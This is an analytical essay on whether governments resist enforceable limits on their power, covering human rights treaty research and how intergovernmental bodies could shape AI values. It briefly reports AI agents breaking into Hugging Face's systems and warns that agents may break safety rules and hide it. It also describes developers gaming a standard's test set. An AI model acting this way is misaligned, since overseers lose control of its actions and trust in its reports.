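The landmine treaty is weaker evidence against a class interest among governments than it may seem. Governments use mines mainly against other armies, so a government that gives them up keeps nearly all its power over its own people. It gives up much more of that power when it accepts a court that can rule against it in favor of one of its own prisoners.

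### Who wanted a European court of human rights

Governments negotiated the European Convention on Human Rights in 1949 and 1950. It created a court where people can sue their own governments, and governments usually obey its rulings. For example, when the court ruled against Britain's ban on gay people in the armed forces, the British government immediately announced that it would comply.

Moravcsik, in *The Origins of Human Rights Regimes* (2000), asked why any government would want this. He used the negotiation records and British cabinet and Foreign Office papers to compare governments' positions on whether every member should have to let individuals bring complaints and whether every member should have to accept the court's jurisdiction. He then sorted the governments by how long their countries had been democratic.

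| Type of government | Wanted both to be compulsory | Opposed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic since some point between 1920 and 1950 | Austria, France, Iceland, Ireland, Italy, West Germany | None |
| Democratic since before 1920 | Belgium | Britain, Denmark, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Norway, Sweden |
| Unstable or not fully democratic | None | Greece, Turkey |

Britain and Scandinavia resisted in the human rights negotiations, and Belgium joined the supporters only late. We would expect Britain and Scandinavia to have led if powerful democracies had imposed human rights on weaker countries, or if the countries most committed to rights had persuaded the others.

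Moravcsik argues that new democracies wanted to limit what their successors could do. Every government that accepts a court will sometimes lose a case, which is inconvenient. In return, it gets some protection if enemies of democracy come to power. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the inconvenience is a loss of 2 and that the protection would be worth 40 if it were needed. An Italian government that thinks there is a 10% chance of needing it expects a benefit of 4, so it wants the court. A British government that puts the chance at 1% expects a benefit of only 0.4, so it does not. A dictator would face the inconvenience and has no wish to protect democracy.

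The debates fit this account. Pierre-Henri Teitgen, the French politician who did most to promote the convention, asked whether Fascism would have triumphed in Italy if an international court had tried the murder of Giacomo Matteotti, a socialist whom Fascists killed in 1924. British officials had no such worry about their own country. The Foreign Office told the cabinet that the convention matched British law except in a few trivial cases. Yet one ministerial brief warned that a right to complain would encourage "Communists, crooks, and cranks of every type". The foreign minister, Ernest Bevin, told his negotiators to veto any compulsory right of complaint even if Britain stood alone. The governments made both the right of complaint and the court's jurisdiction optional, and all the members later accepted them.

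Fifteen governments are a small sample, and the convention's first serious test had mixed results. After army officers seized power in Greece in 1967, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands brought a case against them. All four had opposed compulsory enforcement in 1950, when it might have been used against their own governments. The convention's investigators found that the Greek regime tortured prisoners, and the regime then left the convention. The case embarrassed the regime but did not remove it, and Greece rejoined in 1974, after the officers had fallen.

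Moravcsik's earlier account of ministers who use treaties to get round parliament also depends on treaties being hard for the next government to undo. Ministers can use this difficulty to weaken citizens' control, although Italy's government used it to protect that control. Autocrats can use it too. Moravcsik's examples include the Concert of Europe, in which nineteenth-century monarchs helped keep one another in power.

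His research also contains some of the best evidence *for* a class interest. In the early 1950s, when the UN was negotiating a covenant on civil and political rights, the United States and Britain sided with the Soviet Union, China, South Africa and Iran against compulsory enforcement. Newer democracies in continental Europe, Latin America and Asia wanted it. Cold War enemies rejected a workable safeguard that other governments had proposed, which meets two conditions of the test for collusion. The established democracies had a respectable reason, since foreign judges could overrule laws that an elected parliament had passed, but the Soviet Union could hardly claim the same reason.

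### What happens after governments ratify

In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, Hathaway (2002) compared the records of 166 countries over nearly forty years on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. Countries that had ratified a treaty generally had better records than countries that had not. But the two groups also differed in other ways, so she used statistical models to allow for economic development, wars, the level of democracy and other influences.

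The advantage then disappeared. Hathaway found no treaty that was reliably associated with better practices and several that were associated with worse ones, including the Genocide Convention and, in some versions of the analysis, the torture convention. Full democracies that ratified did better than expected on some measures, such as women's seats in parliament, but worse than expected on torture. In a later article for general readers, Hathaway noted that Algeria, China and Turkey, all with well-documented records of abuse, had joined the torture convention.

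She suggested that governments get credit for ratifying a treaty whether or not they follow it. If hardly anyone checks, that credit may relieve the pressure on them to change. She did not conclude that treaties cause abuse, because abusive governments may be more eager to ratify, and outsiders may learn more about abuses in countries that have ratified.

The political scientist Beth Simmons thought earlier researchers had looked for an average effect of human rights treaties when they should have expected the effect to vary by country. Like Bull, she says that before the later twentieth century there was a "conspiracy of mutual state silence" about how governments treated their people. She accepts that governments still have little interest in enforcing rights in one another's countries. Enforcement therefore has to come from people at home, who need both a reason to demand their rights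 and some chance of getting them. She expects treaties to matter most in countries between stable democracies, where people already have most of these rights, and stable autocracies, where they have little chance of winning them.

Simmons (2009), in *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, tested whether ratifying human rights treaties improves governments' practices, using statistics on civil and political rights, torture, women's rights and children's rights, and case studies of Chile, Israel, Japan and Colombia. She found that it did on average, especially in the large group of countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies. This supports limited optimism, since the people who most need protection often live where the treaties help least.

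*Reflections on Mobilizing for Human Rights* (Simmons, 2012) describes her later study of whether people care about such promises. Simmons asked well-informed people in the United States and Colombia whether their government should obey rules against psychological abuse of detainees even if this made it harder to get intelligence. A random half were also told that the torture convention, which their country had ratified, outlaws such abuse. The answers suggested that people hold their governments to a treaty when they know about it. A government that controls the news can therefore weaken a treaty without openly breaking it.

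Simmons also found that governments are more likely to ratify when many of their neighbours have. Fear of a future dictator, which Moravcsik emphasised, is evidently only one of their reasons.

A country's courts can affect both whether its government ratifies a human rights treaty and whether it complies. Research that Simmons cites links specific treaty commitments to more human rights cases in a country's own courts, and links such cases to better treatment of people. But a government that expects its judges to enforce a treaty has more reason not to ratify it. Powell and Staton, in *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violation* (2009), therefore argue that researchers should study the decisions to ratify and to comply together. Otherwise, a treaty could look ineffective because the governments it would have restrained didn't ratify it.

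### Why dictators join the torture convention

Dictatorships can join the torture convention for reasons unrelated to ending torture. Vreeland (2008), in *Political Institutions and Human Rights*, studied 119 dictatorships between 1985 and 1996, starting from the puzzle that those that tortured more were more likely to join.

He traced both facts to political parties. A dictator who bans every party but his own can frighten most people into obedience, so he has less reason to torture them. A dictator who tolerates several parties has more critics, and some of them go further than he will allow, so more of them are jailed and tortured. But the parties can also press him for concessions, and signing the convention is an easy one to make.

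Vreeland used a statistical model that allowed for population, trade, civil war and other influences. He estimated that a typical dictatorship with several parties had a 14% chance of moving from low to high levels of torture in the following year, compared with 7% for one without several parties. Dictatorships with several parties were also more than twice as likely to sign the convention in a given year. Once he took parties into account, the amount of torture had no clear effect on whether a dictatorship joined.

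Governments conceded little by joining the treaty because they could do so without letting its committee of experts hear complaints against them. Article 21 lets other governments complain to the committee about a member, and Article 22 lets individuals do so, but each article applies only if the member has separately accepted it. Of the dictatorships Vreeland examined, 38 ratified the convention and only five accepted those two articles.

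*Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?* (Rosendorff, 2011) models a dictator who signs the treaty and then openly tortures people to prove to his opponents that he will do whatever it takes to stay in power. The model predicts that dictators who torture more are more likely to sign, and that signers stay in office longer. Vreeland, by contrast, thinks a dictator who rules by fear avoids the treaty because signing would make him look soft to his opponents. On either account, a government can use a treaty meant to protect people to hold on to power.

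A dictator can also misjudge the consequences of joining a treaty. Augusto Pinochet's government in Chile signed the UN Convention against Torture in 1987, the year it legalised opposition parties, and ratified it in 1988. Ten years later, British police arrested Pinochet in London at the request of a Spanish judge, and Britain's highest court relied on the convention when it ruled that he could be extradited for torture. The British government eventually sent him home because of his health.

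### Stricter monitors and worse-looking records

All these studies depend on what outsiders know about abuses that governments try to hide. Suppose a government tortures 100 people a year and monitors find out about 20 of them. After it joins a treaty, it tortures 60 people a year, but monitors are better informed and find out about 30. The number of known victims rises by 50%, although the government tortures 40% fewer people.

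*Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time* (Fariss, 2014) argues that something like this has happened around the world. Most researchers score countries on human rights from the annual reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department. Over the decades these monitors have searched harder for abuse, looked in more places and counted more acts as abuse. Judges have changed their standards too. In 1999 the European Court of Human Rights said that acts it had once classed as "inhuman and degrading treatment" might count as torture in future.

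To correct for this, Fariss built a statistical model of 9,267 country-years from 1949 to 2010 that allowed the monitors' standard to change. His fixed point of comparison was records of genocide and other mass killings, which researchers update as they learn more about past events. His estimates show that governments treated people better over time. They also show that countries that ratified the torture convention respected rights more, the opposite of what Hathaway had found.

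The correction is controversial. Cingranelli and Filippov (2018), in *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?*, repeated the analysis with random numbers in place of the data on common abuses such as torture and political imprisonment, and found the same improvement. It disappeared when they gave every type of abuse equal weight. Cingranelli had helped create one of the sets of scores that Fariss criticised. Fariss replied in 2019 that they had misunderstood the problem, which lies in how monitors write their reports rather than in how academics score them. If mass killing has declined while ordinary police brutality has not, both sides could be partly right, but the convention was meant to protect prisoners from that brutality.

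A broader review offers little evidence that treaties relying on goodwill work. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Hoffman, Baral and colleagues combined the results of 82 of the better studies on treaties of all kinds. Agreements on trade and finance usually worked, but those on human rights and most other subjects usually did not. A means of enforcement was the only design feature that seemed likely to help. Bevin had fought compulsory enforcement in 1950, and most of the dictatorships Vreeland studied declined outside scrutiny.

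### Votes for workers and employers

Campaigners in Oslo could speak but not vote. The International Labour Organization (ILO), which governments founded in 1919 to set standards for working conditions, gives representatives of employers and workers a vote. Each member state sends four delegates to its annual conference: two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. They vote individually, and adopting a new convention requires two-thirds of the votes.

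Governments therefore hold half the votes. To pass a convention, all the governments together would still need a third of the employers' and workers' delegates, and all the employers and workers together would need a third of the government delegates. The workers could block a convention without any employers if slightly more than a sixth of the government delegates joined them, but no government could block one alone.

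Governments must then bring each new convention before their parliament or other competent authority, normally within a year, even if their labour minister voted against it. In Moravcsik's theory, by contrast, the interior minister takes a question abroad to keep it away from parliament. Parliament can still refuse to ratify the convention.

Delegates to the ILO's conference can also file a complaint against a government that breaks a convention it has ratified. In 1996, 25 workers' delegates filed one over forced labour in Myanmar, when few governments were putting much pressure on its military rulers. An ILO inquiry found in 1998 that the practice was widespread and systematic. In 2000 the conference asked members to review their dealings with Myanmar, the first time it had used that power. The military government let an ILO liaison officer into the country in 2002, but the army has used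 forced labour again since its coup in 2021.

The ILO's method has weaknesses. Governments formally nominate all four delegates. They must consult the main unions and employers' associations, but a government that controls the unions may in effect get a third vote. Street traders and unemployed people seldom have a delegate of their own. Employers and workers in an industry can also share an interest against everyone else, for instance in keeping out cheaper foreign goods. Giving votes to other groups makes it harder for governments to act as a class, but some of those groups will have class interests too.

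### Officials and judges with some independence

People without a vote may find an ally among international officials, who are supposed to serve their organisation and not their home government. In *Rules for the World* (2004), the political scientists Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore argued that these officials have real power because governments need their expertise and value their reputation for impartiality. This often lets officials define a problem and decide what would count as solving it. The UN refugee agency, for example, gradually came to help many more people than governments had intended when they set it up.

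Barnett and Finnemore thought officials could use this power badly, because bureaucracies can become so attached to their own rules and routines that they defeat their own purpose. One of their cases is the same refugee agency, which helped return Rohingya from Bangladesh to Myanmar in the mid-1990s although many had not freely chosen to go.

Vaubel warned of collusion between governments in 1986. In 2006 he argued that the officials themselves also have interests, such as bigger budgets, more staff and more influence. Voters are many steps removed from them, and with each step away from the officials, the people in charge know less about what they are doing and have less reason to stop them. If he is right, making officials independent of governments does not make them loyal to the public.

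The European Court of Human Rights has partly avoided this problem because it rules on complaints that people bring rather than choosing its own projects. Hawkins and Jacoby (2008) found that in its first two decades, the court reassured governments through its conduct while becoming more open to outsiders. That openness, together with growing experience and visibility, later made it more independent. Its judges now serve a single nine-year term, so they cannot earn reappointment by pleasing a government.

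### Which version of the claim survives

From the start, six governments wanted the European convention to have a compulsory court, and every member eventually accepted one. This refutes the strong version of the class-interest claim, that governments will not give outsiders real power to enforce limits on them.

The evidence better fits a weaker version of the claim, that governments tend to resist enforcement more than promises. Almost any government will endorse a list of rights, but far fewer will let a prisoner complain to a foreign judge, a reluctance that democracies and dictatorships have shared. Even the safeguards that large majorities kept in the cybercrime treaty were ones that each government's own courts would apply.

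This tendency should be strongest where governments decide by consensus and in private, and where only other governments may bring complaints against them. It weakens when independent courts hear complaints from ordinary people, when campaigners can tell the public what a delegate said, and when people outside government have votes.

It also weakens when the people in office can imagine a dangerous successor. Italian ministers in 1950 knew that danger from experience, having lived under Mussolini. A government has less reason to limit its successor's power if it expects to be replaced only by a respectable opposition, and a ruler who does not expect to be replaced has no reason to do so.

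## How an intergovernmental body could shape what AI values

Governments make promises more readily than they accept enforcement, and so far they have agreed to very little on AI that is enforceable. As of December 2026, no intergovernmental body sets the values of AI models. Premise 4, that such a body's decisions would shape how AI behaves, therefore concerns a process that nobody has yet completed.

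Two new UN bodies might begin to shape what AI values. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Their mandate, the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives them no power over governments or companies. The panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and Camelli and de Mooij describe the Dialogue as a "non-negotiating format".

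Both bodies kept to this in 2026. The panel published a preliminary report in July, but its co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Dialogue in Geneva that month (CADE, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*). Its main product was an 18-page summary. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) notes that governments still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in May 2027, must try to get governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities.

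China has started a separate body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed its founding agreement in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Iran, Sudan, Togo, Brunei and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The United States leads a group called Pax Silica that aims to secure supplies of chips and other materials for AI. Kazakhstan joined both groups within a month, but few other governments seem likely to join both. The two groups would have to agree on any single set of values for all AI.

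### From an agreed text to a trained model

Suppose that governments nevertheless agreed on this clause: "AI must not help to identify people for taking part in a peaceful assembly." The clause would affect what models do only after five steps:

1. Delegates agree on the text.
2. Countries turn it into national law, or a standards body turns it into a technical standard.
3. The law or standard gives developers duties.
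4. Developers write a matching rule into their model specifications.
5. Training teaches models to follow the rule.

Delegates can weaken the clause while they draft it. If they inserted "lawful" before "peaceful assembly", a government could use AI to identify people at any march it had banned. They can also narrow what a text covers, as they did with the UN panel's mandate. In June 2025, a UN General Assembly draft excluded military AI from the resolution. By July, a later draft had extended the exclusion to all "activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", and the final text has the same limit. The panel's experts are therefore not allowed to report on military AI, even if they consider it the most urgent subject.

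At the second step, the United States and China matter far more than other countries because they have about 75% and 15% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, according to the panel's report. If neither passed the clause into law, the other 191 UN members would have to impose it on foreign developers by controlling access to their markets. That is feasible for a market as large as the EU but not for one as small as Togo.

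Technical standards can spread without parliamentary approval, and RCC, a regional communications body of post-Soviet states, lists harmonising them among WAICO's main functions. But a standard has to turn a value into something engineers can measure. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, counts 117 AI standards by mid-2024, up from 3 in 2018, but finds no agreed definitions of "fairness" or "safety". The body's experts thought some standards had become "divorced from the values that they were intended to uphold". A standard for the clause might require models to refuse 90% of a list of test requests about protests. A developer could pass by training its model only on requests like those.

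Developers' duties depend on whom the law exempts. The EU's AI Act, adopted jointly by member governments and the elected European Parliament, applies directly to companies. IPS's *AI Governance* (2025) points out that the act bans emotion recognition in schools and workplaces but lets police and immigration officers use it, and that it exempts systems used for national security. A company that sold a security service software for identifying marchers might have no duty under such a law.

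Developers also decide how to comply. In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) advise them to interpret legal demands to omit information as narrowly as the law allows, and to disclose what they have done. But no honest model can meet a demand to state falsehoods, so the developer must either obey or leave the market. Kazeev and Phan note that companies have done both.

The clause would conflict with some of the specification's many other rules. For example, if a missing teenager was last seen at a march, a model with a duty to help find missing people would have a reason to identify the marchers. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated over 300,000 requests that force a model to choose between two values. On more than 70,000 of them, twelve leading models behaved very differently from one another. Strong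 disagreement was often a sign that a specification contradicted itself or left a gap.

Training can distort whatever values remain. Because developers cannot insert a value into a model directly, they reward behaviour that scores well on a measurable substitute. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) argues that nobody can specify such an objective completely and correctly. For example, a model trained to refuse requests about protests might refuse to help a journalist estimate the size of a march but help an official who calls the march a riot.

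A more basic problem is that an AI pursuing its own goals would not reliably serve governments or people, whatever text they had agreed on. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI examined what had happened. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) warns that agents can acquire their own goals from the way developers now train them, and may then break safety rules on purpose and hide it.

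All five steps take time. The panel estimates that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. If governments needed one year to agree on a text and two more to pass laws, that length would double five to nine times before developers had to comply. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio as saying that AI is outpacing governments' ability to adapt.

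### Why some clauses would survive better than others

Some clauses would be more likely than others to affect what models do. Suppose a clause has a 0.8 probability of surviving each of the four steps after the agreement. Its overall chance of affecting what models do is then 0.8⁴, or about 41%. But governments control two of these steps, national law and developers' duties. If they want the clause, for instance because it makes models help the police, its chance of surviving each of those two steps might be 0.95, which raises the overall chance to about 58%. If the clause restrains governments, its chance at each might be 0.5, which lowers the overall chance to 16%.

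These numbers are invented, and a real clause might do better, for example in a country with strong courts. But they show how a text that is even-handed between states and people could still produce AI that favours states.

Some values reach AI more directly, when a company chooses to adopt them, as Anthropic did in drawing on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Intergovernmental bodies now encourage companies to make such choices. The Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) describes a project, launched in Geneva in July, in which the UN human rights office will help build human rights checks into the design of AI products. In October the Council of Europe (2026), the organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights, signed a cooperation agreement with Microsoft to promote human rights in the age of AI. This approach suits human-centric values, but it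 lasts only as long as the company is willing.

One government can also act alone as a customer, without needing a treaty or a new law. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that, according to Tanner and colleagues, orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products.

Premise 4 is therefore too strong. A body of governments could shape AI's behaviour if the United States and China, or a market as large as the EU, enforced its decisions. Without that enforcement, its decisions would mostly be advice that developers could ignore.

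### What the existing texts contain

An agreement could favour states in three ways. It could set rules for what AI must or must not do, for example by requiring models to report plans for unauthorised protests. It could determine whose orders AI accepts, by placing a country's government above the developer and the user. Or it could leave a subject out, so that each government decides for itself.

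Rules about whose orders AI must follow could have the greatest effect, because a model that must obey the government will do so even in situations nobody foresaw. A list of required and forbidden actions covers only the situations its drafters thought of. Delegates can agree most easily to leave something out, because none of them has to defend an omission.

The table compares four texts with the four interests of governments. UNESCO is the UN's agency for education, science and culture. Resolution 78/265 was the General Assembly's first resolution on AI in general. The Global Digital Compact is a set of principles that governments annexed to a broader agreement, the Pact for the Future.

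| | UNESCO recommendation (2021) | Resolution 78/265 (2024) | Global Digital Compact (2024) | Mandate of the panel and Dialogue (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding on governments? | No | No | No | No, though it sets up two UN bodies |
| Surveillance | AI should not be used for mass surveillance or social scoring | Stop using AI that cannot comply with human rights law; no specific limit on surveillance | Surveillance laws must comply with international law | No rule; human rights are one of seven topics for discussion |
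| Control of information | Protect free expression and access to information | Encourage labels on AI-generated content | Refrain from internet shutdowns | No rule |
| Military strength | As a rule, AI should not make life-and-death decisions | Non-military uses only | Military AI left to another part of the Pact | Non-military uses only |
| Freedom from interference | States may regulate data on their territory, within international law | Rules should fit national policies and priorities | National policies apply, alongside human rights commitments | Reports may not prescribe policy |

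UNESCO's members did better on surveillance than the argument implies. All 193, including China and Russia, accepted the recommendation's sentence against mass surveillance and social scoring. The United States was not a member at the time. But UNESCO cannot punish a member for ignoring that sentence, and the recommendation does not define "mass surveillance", so a government could claim that identifying the organisers of one march is ordinary police work.

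The Compact also offers some evidence against the argument. When the Assembly was about to adopt the Pact in September 2024, Russia proposed adding that the UN must not intervene in matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for African states, asked the Assembly not to consider the proposal, and the Assembly agreed by 143 votes to 7. Many of the governments in the majority care strongly about non-interference. They probably wanted to save a package they had negotiated for months, and the UN Charter already contained the principle. Still, they refused to join Russia in strengthening it.

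The omissions in these texts fit the argument better. The UN General Assembly left military AI out of its general texts and addressed it separately in *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, which notes a decision by heads of state and government to "continue to assess" the risks. None of the four texts specifies whose orders an AI model should accept, beyond general calls for human oversight, and close supervision by a secret police officer would count as human oversight.

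### What governments wanted in 2026

Governments' statements in Geneva show how hard it would be to fill these gaps. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports that the EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in international human rights law. The Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom in its statement. Türkiye and Japan did not mention human rights either. Japan is a stable democracy, so a government's silence on human rights is not good evidence that it wants to avoid limits on its power.

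Over 1,500 written submissions preceded the meeting. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group that ranked capacity-building (helping countries develop and use AI) first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A government might want AI for policing, but a health ministry without a data centre might want it to help treat patients. The UN's advisory body found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, had joined none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. People in those countries have good reason to worry about missing out on AI's benefits as well as about being watched with it.

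The United States made a version of the class-interest argument when it voted against appointing the panel's members in early 2026. A UN General Assembly record shows that the Assembly had created the panel without a vote in August 2025. Only Paraguay joined the United States in opposing the appointments, and 117 countries voted in favour. According to Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*, the American diplomat Lauren Lovelace refused to cede authority to bodies that might be "influenced by authoritarian regimes seeking to impose their vision of controlled surveillance societies". She applied this suspicion only to other governments, although her own was pressing Anthropic at the time to accept all lawful uses of its AI.

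### The banned march under three rules

Suppose the Budapest police had asked an AI system in June 2025 to use photographs, posts and phone records to identify the organisers of the Pride march. Its answer would have depended on which rule governments had agreed on.

An AI following the rule "obey the recognised government" identifies the organisers and has nothing to decide unless two groups claim to be the government. In Myanmar, it would have to know whether "recognised" means holding the UN seat. If so, it would obey the side that the UN ambassador represents and refuse the army that controls the capital.

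Under the rule "allow any lawful use", the AI checks the law before it answers. Hungarian law banned the march and allowed facial recognition, so the AI identifies the organisers here too. It would probably have refused after the European Court of Justice's ruling in April 2026, ten months after the march.

The two rules differ only to the extent that someone other than the government can decide what is lawful. A ruler who controls both the legislature and the courts can make any request lawful by changing the law first. This takes a little time and may attract attention, but the AI will then do whatever he orders. Independent courts make the difference real, though they may act too late to help the people involved.

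The word "any" also matters, because an AI can obey the law without allowing every lawful use. Kazeev and Phan want AI to be bound by law in that it should not help people fabricate evidence, pay bribes or evade the courts, but they do not think it must carry out every lawful request. Such an AI could still refuse a lawful request to find marchers, unless it were required to allow any lawful use.

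The rule would also have to specify which country's law applies. An organiser who has fled to Lisbon may have broken her home country's law but not Portugal's. If governments copied the telegraph clause, each would apply its own law on its own territory, so the AI would help police in her home country trace her.

The third rule is "refuse to help violate listed human rights". Peaceful assembly is on every major list, but the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets governments restrict it when necessary in a democratic society, for example to protect public order or morals. The Hungarian government justified its ban as protecting children. If the AI had to accept each government's interpretation of the exceptions, it would identify the organisers again.

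The Covenant's monitoring committee, made up of 18 experts who do not represent their governments, has read the same right differently. In 2020 it said that facial recognition can violate the privacy of people in a crowd, and that governments may not restrict assemblies out of opposition to expressions of sexual orientation or gender identity. An AI that followed the committee would have refused the request in June 2025 without waiting for a court.

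| Rule | Budapest, June 2025 | Budapest after the April 2026 ruling | A country whose ruler controls the courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the recognised government | Identifies the organisers | Identifies them if the government still asks | Identifies them |
| Allow any lawful use | Identifies them | Probably refuses | Identifies them |
| Respect listed rights, as the government interprets them | Identifies them | Depends on whether the government accepts the ruling | Identifies them |
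| Respect listed rights, as independent experts interpret them | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

The police could get around even the last version by telling the AI that the photographs show a riot, or by dividing the job into harmless-looking parts, such as matching faces in one request and addresses in another. The AI may be unable to check what the police are doing. LaCroix points out the reverse problem, that an AI with a perfectly specified objective can still go wrong if its overseers cannot check what it is doing.

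The AI could also refuse too often. If someone attacks the marchers with a bottle, the police need to identify the attacker from the same photographs to protect the marchers' right to safety. A good rule would have to separate the two requests. A blanket ban on identifying anyone at a protest would be easier to train into the AI, but it would also protect the attacker.

### Gabriel's case for human rights

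Although people disagree about what human rights require, Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, defended them as a basis for AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argued that the task is to find fair principles that people can accept despite their different moral beliefs, rather than to discover the true moral theory and build it into AI. People would still reasonably disagree about that theory, so whoever chose it would be imposing it on everyone else.

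Human rights are one candidate for the values an intergovernmental body could choose for AI, because people can support them for different reasons. A Muslim, a Confucian and a secular liberal may disagree about why torture is wrong and still agree that nobody should be tortured. Philosophers call this an overlapping consensus.

Gabriel considered two other ways to find fair principles. One is to ask what people would choose if they did not know their place in society. They would have reason to worry more about being a marcher than an interior minister, since there are far more marchers. The other is to combine people's actual views through voting or discussion. That gives everyone a say, but a majority may have little sympathy for an unpopular minority's march.

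Human rights are a minimum, so they leave much of an AI's behaviour open. They also mostly concern how governments should treat people, and someone has to work out what they require of a machine that a government is using. Gabriel's argument supports including human rights in AI's values but does not settle who should interpret them.

Governments should not necessarily negotiate a new list for AI. Kazeev and Phan warn that a negotiation may end up endorsing harmful values when some of the parties hold them. Governments writing a new list by consensus could drop a right because one of them objected. A short clause referring to the existing list and the committee's interpretations would give them fewer opportunities to drop rights, although they would still have to agree on the clause.

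### Compared with the other possible authors

If governments do not set AI's values together, someone else will, and they will have interests of their own too. The UN's advisory body wrote that the concentration of decision-making in the AI industry "cannot be justified". A company answers to its investors and customers, and a farmer in Togo is probably neither. Togo's government can vote at the UN but not at OpenAI, though it may represent her poorly.

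Company-written specifications have so far been fairly good. OpenAI's rules out persecution and mass surveillance, and Claude's requires it to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately. But companies can rewrite these documents whenever they like, and the 2026 version of Claude's constitution dropped the term "human rights". The companies also sell to governments, which can threaten to take their business elsewhere, so a specification may protect people only until a large customer objects.

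Members of the public have drafted rules as well. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for an AI and vote on one another's proposals. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's by roughly half and put more weight on objectivity and impartiality. A model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's, and performed about equally well on tests of language and mathematics.

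OpenAI tried something similar in 2025, when it asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge its models' answers. Their judgments mostly agreed with its Model Spec, and OpenAI revised some passages where they did not. These exercises show that ordinary people can write usable rules. But both companies chose the questions and kept the final decision, and nobody has shown that the public's rules would survive a dispute with a government.

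Independent experts know more about AI than most delegates do, but someone has to appoint them. The UN secretary-general selected the 40 members of the UN's AI panel from more than 2,600 candidates, and the General Assembly appointed them. Ukraine abstained because it objected to a Russian member. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* says that scientists need to be free of political influence to be credible, but governments use their findings only if the findings fit political realities. If the panel wrote rules instead of reports, governments would have more reason to fight over its membership.

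A single powerful government would probably write the most partial rules for AI. China's rules protect the socialist system, and the American rules for federal purchases reflect the president's view of diversity programmes. If the two governments had to agree on a text, each would presumably strike out what served only the other. The best argument for an intergovernmental body is that its text should therefore be less nationalistic than anything a single government would write. But while negotiation tends to remove rules that benefit one government at another's expense, it leaves in those that benefit all of them.

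*The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) observes that including every country gives the UN its legitimacy but also makes it hard to move beyond the lowest common denominator. Companies and campaigners can speak at the Dialogue, but *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) finds that states still make the decisive choices in such forums, from setting the agenda to carrying out agreements. Giving outsiders votes, as the International Labour Organization does, would change that more than inviting them to speak does.

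Adding companies wouldn't necessarily make up for governments' bias either. In July 2026 Rwanda's president, the head of the software company Salesforce and the head of the ITU launched a commission on AI with about 44 members, mostly heads of state, UN officials and executives from companies such as Nvidia, Amazon and Anthropic. Its first priority is to help the 2.2 billion people who are offline. But because governments want to buy AI that companies want to sell, such a group might not object to a clause that served both at the expense of people under surveillance.

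Who can write the rules most impartially depends on the subject. On fraud, child abuse material or fair access to AI, governments acting together probably have fewer conflicts of interest than the companies whose products the rules would cover, and they can represent countries that have no leading developer. On surveillance, protest and obedience to officials, governments would be writing rules about their own power. Independent courts and expert committees are better placed to interpret those rules, and public panels could help to write them. Governments could still try to present a subject from the second group as one from the first, as Hungary's did when it described its ban on Pride as child protection.
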